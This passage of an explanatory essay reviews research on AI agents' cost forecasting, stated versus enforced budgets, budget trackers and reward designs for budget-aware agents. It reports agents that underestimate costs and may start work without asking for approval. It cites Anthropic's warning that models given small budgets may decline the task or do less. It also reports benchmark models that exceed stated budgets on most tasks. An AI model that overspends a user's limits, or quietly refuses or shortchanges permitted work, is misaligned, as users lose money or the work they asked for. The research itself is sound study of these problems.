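This suggests that the underestimation in the earlier tests isn't a fixed trait of language models. It doesn't establish that newer models have stopped underestimating token use, because these models forecast minutes instead of tokens, used their maximum reasoning effort, and had no budget to compare with the forecast. The errors are also still large. If Fable forecasts ten minutes, a task with a typical error takes about four minutes or 26.

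Even time already spent was hard to judge without a record. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol how long a finished run had taken, its answer was typically off by 7% if it had timestamps and other time cues, and by a factor of more than five if it didn't. Developers who want good forecasts from an agent should therefore give the model a running total.

### An accurate forecast and an acceptable price

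Lin and colleagues told the model its budget in all of their tests, but a user who writes "fix this bug" doesn't state one. To know whether the job will cost too much, the agent has to forecast the cost and infer the user's unstated limit, and it can get either wrong.

Suppose the user would accept $5 and the job will cost $8. An agent that forecasts $8 but has no idea of the limit can still quote the price and ask for approval. An agent that correctly guesses the $5 limit but forecasts $3 will start without asking, and the user will find out later. For computing costs, a good forecast can therefore partly make up for not knowing the limit, but the agent still needs a rough idea of the limit to avoid asking about every 40-cent job.

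Purchases are different because the agent can usually see the price before it pays. The hotel lists the room at $950, so the conference agent doesn't need to forecast the cost. It does need to know whether the traveller would mind paying that much, which none of these experiments measured. Even in Warehouse, where the agent spends money, the researchers supplied every limit as a number.

The answer "impossible" also covers two situations that a user would want to treat differently. The agent may be unable to do the job at any price, or it may be able to finish for slightly more than the budget. If it has spent $4 of a $5 budget and correctly forecasts another $2, it can't finish within the budget, but many users would now pay the $2 even if they would have refused a $6 job at the start. The agent can't learn about that change from a forecast of its own costs.

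## What agents do when they are told their budget

An agent can work under a hard cap, such as the employer's $1,000 card limit, without knowing about it. An agent that did know could skip optional searches, reserve enough to finish the booking, or warn the traveller at the start that $1,000 won't be enough. It could also take the limit as a sign that a $950 room is fine.

Developers therefore have to decide whether to show the agent its budget as well as whether to enforce it.

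### Anthropic's advisory budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a budget that is shown to the model but not enforced by software. The developer allots at least 20,000 tokens to a whole task, and Anthropic's servers add a running countdown to the conversation. The model can use the countdown to prioritize its work and save enough tokens for a proper summary at the end. It must still estimate how many tokens the remaining work will take, and Lin and colleagues found that models tend to underestimate this.

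Anthropic calls the budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed it to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt, which would help the conference agent if it ran low halfway through a booking. The enforced limit is a separate setting, `max_tokens`, which cuts off each reply at a set length. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens per reply, an agent that makes 30 calls can write up to 300,000 tokens, whatever its task budget. A developer who needs a firm cap on the whole run needs software that adds up the tokens used across calls.

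The countdown doesn't match the bill either, because it counts each piece of text once, while the customer pays for it again whenever the program resends the conversation. In Anthropic's example of a three-turn security check, the countdown drops by 19,000 tokens. The program sends about 20,800 tokens over the three turns and the model writes 15,000, so the customer pays for about 35,800, some at the lower price for cached text.

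Anthropic warns that a model given far too small a budget may decline the task, do much less than the user asked, or stop early. It advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use and start with a budget that would cover 99% of those tasks. This avoids needless refusals, but the model can then infer very little from the budget about how many tokens a normal task should use. If most tasks use 30,000 tokens and a few use 150,000, the model starts every task with a countdown from 150,000.

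### A placebo test of telling the agent

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) separately tested the effects of enforcing a budget and telling the agent about it in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*. In their main experiment, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B tried to repair 136 short faulty programs, four times each under five arrangements. After each attempt, it learned how many hidden tests the program had passed and could try again. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

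In one condition, the researchers gave the model an irrelevant sentence saying that the task was part of a batch of evaluations. This control let them separate the effect of the budget from the effect of adding any sentence.

| What the model was told | Enforced cap | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| The budget | None | 76.5% | 9,281 |
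| Nothing | 1,532 tokens | 53.5% | 630 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 1,532 tokens | 60.7% | 602 |
| The budget | 1,532 tokens | 57.9% | 609 |

The model's success rate was 4.4 percentage points higher when it was told about the cap, but 7.2 points higher when it was given an irrelevant sentence as a placebo. The budget sentence therefore did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. Other wordings and a countdown after every turn didn't help noticeably either.

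The stated budget also did little to restrain the model when no software enforced it. The runs without a cap had a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, about 26 times the stated budget. The model reached that ceiling in 121 of 544 runs when the budget was stated and in 136 when it wasn't.

These results come from small models on short tasks. The token budget allowed only two attempts, so even a very capable agent would have had little to plan.

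### Larger allowances for agents that don't track them

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro questions that take persistent web research, with equal limits on searches and page visits. When the agent wasn't told its limits, raising each from 30 to 100 increased its average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2, while accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%. Most of the extra allowance went unused because the agent usually stopped once it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck.

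The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, a message after each tool result that gives the number of calls used and remaining. With limits of 10 calls, the agent with the tracker answered 12.8% of questions correctly at 6.8 cents per question. Without it, the agent needed limits of 100 calls to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents per question.

This seems to contradict Nabi and colleagues, but the Budget Tracker also included advice to try three to five varied searches at once when the agent had plenty of budget, and a single focused search when it was running low. Liu and colleagues didn't test the advice without the numbers, so they can't separate the two effects. With a limit of 50 tool calls, the numbers and advice together raised the share of real software faults that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 36.8% to 55.4%, a far larger gain than the placebo sentence produced in the other study.

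A developer can also have software do the tracking. In Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, the agent explores several lines of research, and the model rates how promising each one is. Software chooses which line to continue, with a probability proportional to

*V*^(1/*b*),

where *V* is the rating and *b* is the fraction of the budget that remains. Suppose two lines have ratings of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the software picks the better one two thirds of the time. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and it picks the better one 94% of the time. The agent therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on its best lead as the budget runs down.

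Li and colleagues compared their method with running independent attempts until the budget ran out and taking the most common answer. Using the open model GPT-OSS-20B, their method answered 33.8% of questions exactly right with five tool calls, slightly more than the 33.4% the simpler method reached with twenty. In a test with ten calls, adding the budget rule to the rest of their method raised the score from 30.9% to 38.8%.

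### Training a model on stated budgets

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tried to teach this skill to the model itself. They used two small versions of the open model Qwen3.5 in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where an agent does everyday digital tasks by writing short programs. Each task had a budget of steps, app calls or tokens. The prompt stated the total, and each later message stated how much was left or how far the model had overspent.

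The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. They compared ten ways of including the budget in the score, and the table describes five. *R* is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and *x* is its spending divided by the budget. The last column shows how far each method's rate of completing tasks within budget fell below the best method's, averaged over all budgets and tests.

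| Method | Score within budget | Score over budget | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | *R* | None; the run stops at the budget | 7.6 points |
| Gate | *R* | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Gate-Neg | *R* | −1 | 6.0 points |
| Linear-Cost | *R* − *x*/2 | *R* − *x*/2, deducting at most 1 | 3.8 points |
| Dual | *R* | *R* minus up to 0.5 for overspending at all and up to 0.5 for the amount | 2.9 points |

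Before this training, the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19%, even though both received the same budget messages. The better scoring methods improved both success within budget and the share of runs that stayed within budget. Agents trained with Gate or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. A model trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step whatever its budget.

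The improvement carried over to new budgets, including some larger than any used in training, and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. Compliance was still imperfect, and Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget needs an enforced cutoff. They ran most methods only once. When they repeated one, its results differed by about ten points at some budgets, so the small gaps between Dual, Gate and Linear-Cost mean little.

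### Can a cap replace the agent's judgement?

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the budget. When a user doesn't give one, a hard cap arguably makes it unnecessary for the agent to guess the implicit limit. The user knows the worst possible loss in advance, and the cap works even if the agent guesses badly or doesn't cooperate. In the program-repair experiment, a cap that the model wasn't told about reduced the tokens spent per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. A hard cap may be enough for cheap, repetitive tasks.

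The same cap also cut the repair rate by 20 points, so the savings are worthwhile only if the user can do without those repairs. The cap is also hard to choose. Under the first rule that Nabi and colleagues tried, the middle cap was too low for even one attempt at seven of eleven sample tasks. A later choice for the tightest cap would have kept 24 of 164 tasks from starting. A household that buys cables, bouquets and groceries has much less information for choosing a cap than these researchers, who had measured costs and nearly uniform tasks.

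Small losses below a cap can also add up, as Albergotti's $5 top-ups did. A cap can spare the agent from inferring the implicit limit when the gap between the two is too small to matter, even after many tasks. For most other tasks, whoever sets the cap, rather than the agent, has to guess that limit.

### Does a cap leave the agent less to infer?

A more modest position is that a cap confines the problem to spending below it. If the conference agent wrongly believes that the traveller would pay $3,000 for a suite, the card declines the charge and the mistake costs nothing. The agent's remaining errors can cost at most the difference between the cap and the traveller's unstated limit. An agent that can see the cap can also use it to estimate how much the user wants to spend. Someone who allows $60 a week for groceries probably doesn't want $5 or $500 worth of food.

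This account fairly describes how a cap limits the size of a mistake, but it overstates how much the cap reduces the agent's need for judgement. Most everyday purchases fall below any practical cap, as Fowler's $31 eggs did. If 195 of an agent's 200 purchases would cost less than the cap anyway, the agent still has to decide whether to make each of those 195.

The agent also has to work out whether the budget is a maximum or a typical amount. The daughter's $60 a week for groceries may already allow for an expensive week, while another user might give $60 as the normal price and not mind paying $63.

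The agent also has to infer what the user wants when the budget is too small, and decide whether to stop, do less or ask for more. If every room costs slightly more than the limit, the traveller would probably want the agent to ask. The reactions Anthropic warns about, such as declining the task or cutting it down, may be sensible for one user and infuriating for another.

### Can a cap make the agent's judgement worse?

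More worryingly, a cap might weaken the restraint it is supposed to back up. The agent might treat the figure as permission to spend, users might stop checking its spending, and developers might put less effort into teaching restraint.

Liu and colleagues' results are useful for the first concern because they measured tool use with and without the Budget Tracker.

| Task | Limit on tool calls | Average calls, limit hidden | Average calls, limit shown |
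|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 10 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Customer service | 30 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Customer service | 50 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Software repair | 50 | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| Software repair | 70 | 53.6 | 55.1 |

In customer service, an agent told it had 50 calls used fewer than seven, although the tracker's message included the instruction to "make the best use of the available resources". In software repair, raising the limit from 50 to 70 led the agent that was told its limit to use about nine more calls. The agent that wasn't told used nearly eight more, so most of the increase came from runs that the lower limit would have cut short.

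*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a stated budget and a price list for ways of finding information, including a basic search for 18 units and a deep research tool for 260. When the budget rose enough to cover the expensive options, GPT-5.4 went from using them on 0% of tasks to only 3%, even though many of the questions required deep research. Other models overspent. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%.

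Training may change how agents respond to a stated budget. Lamb and colleagues' agents generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger, particularly on hard tasks, though their use of app calls changed little. Higher usage generally went with higher success, so much of it was probably useful. But eight of the ten scoring methods don't penalise any usage below the budget. Under Gate, a success scores 1 whether it uses 5% of the budget or all of it. Under Linear-Cost, those successes score 0.975 and 0.5. If a developer used Gate to train a shopping agent with a $60 budget, the score would give the agent no reason to choose a $15 taxi over a $55 one.

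Some developers design their agents to use up the budget. The method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* generally keeps searching after it finds an answer, in case there is a better one. Liu and colleagues built a similar system that starts a new attempt with whatever budget remains. With a limit of 100 searches, it used 87 on average. Compared with the ordinary agent, it raised accuracy from 12.6% to 24.6% and the cost per question from about 10 cents to $1.10. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about $8, which might be worth paying to check a crucial fact for a legal case but not to settle a bet.

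There is direct evidence that agents use most of a stated limit when their developers build them to, but the ordinary agents in these tests often left much of it unspent. None of the experiments compared an agent's spending with a lower limit that the user had kept private, and none of the budgets covered money spent on goods. A better test would give an agent the same shopping request with no budget, with $60, with $100, and with an irrelevant sentence instead of a budget, then compare each order with the most the shopper had privately said they would pay.

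The concern about users is plausible because a person who can lose at most $60 has less reason to check every order. Suppose a cap prevents a $1,000 loss on one order in 500, saving an average of $2 per order. If the user used to remove $3 of unwanted extras from each order and now stops checking, they end up $1 worse off per order.

That may still be worthwhile if checking takes five minutes, since much of a cap's appeal is that the user can stop watching. People also neglect agents that have no cap, as Albergotti did. The experiments above didn't involve people supervising agents, so they don't show how much a cap affects that neglect.

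For developers, the comparison between Trunc and Gate somewhat supports the concern. Trunc enforces a hard cap during training, while Gate lets the model overspend and then gives it no credit. The model trained with Trunc did worse, with an average gap of 7.6 points compared with 3.3 for Gate. When software ends every run at the budget, the model never learns from what happens after it overspends. Lamb and colleagues add that obeying the budget in training therefore doesn't show that the model would stop by itself.

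A developer can avoid this problem by turning the cap off during training in a simulation and on again when the agent handles real money. Teaching the model to spend less than its budget needn't hurt performance much, since Linear-Cost did nearly as well as Gate. But the developer has to measure how much the agent spends to know whether it has learned to spend less. Under Lamb and colleagues' main measure, success within budget, an agent gets full credit even if it spends the whole budget on a task that needed a tenth of it.
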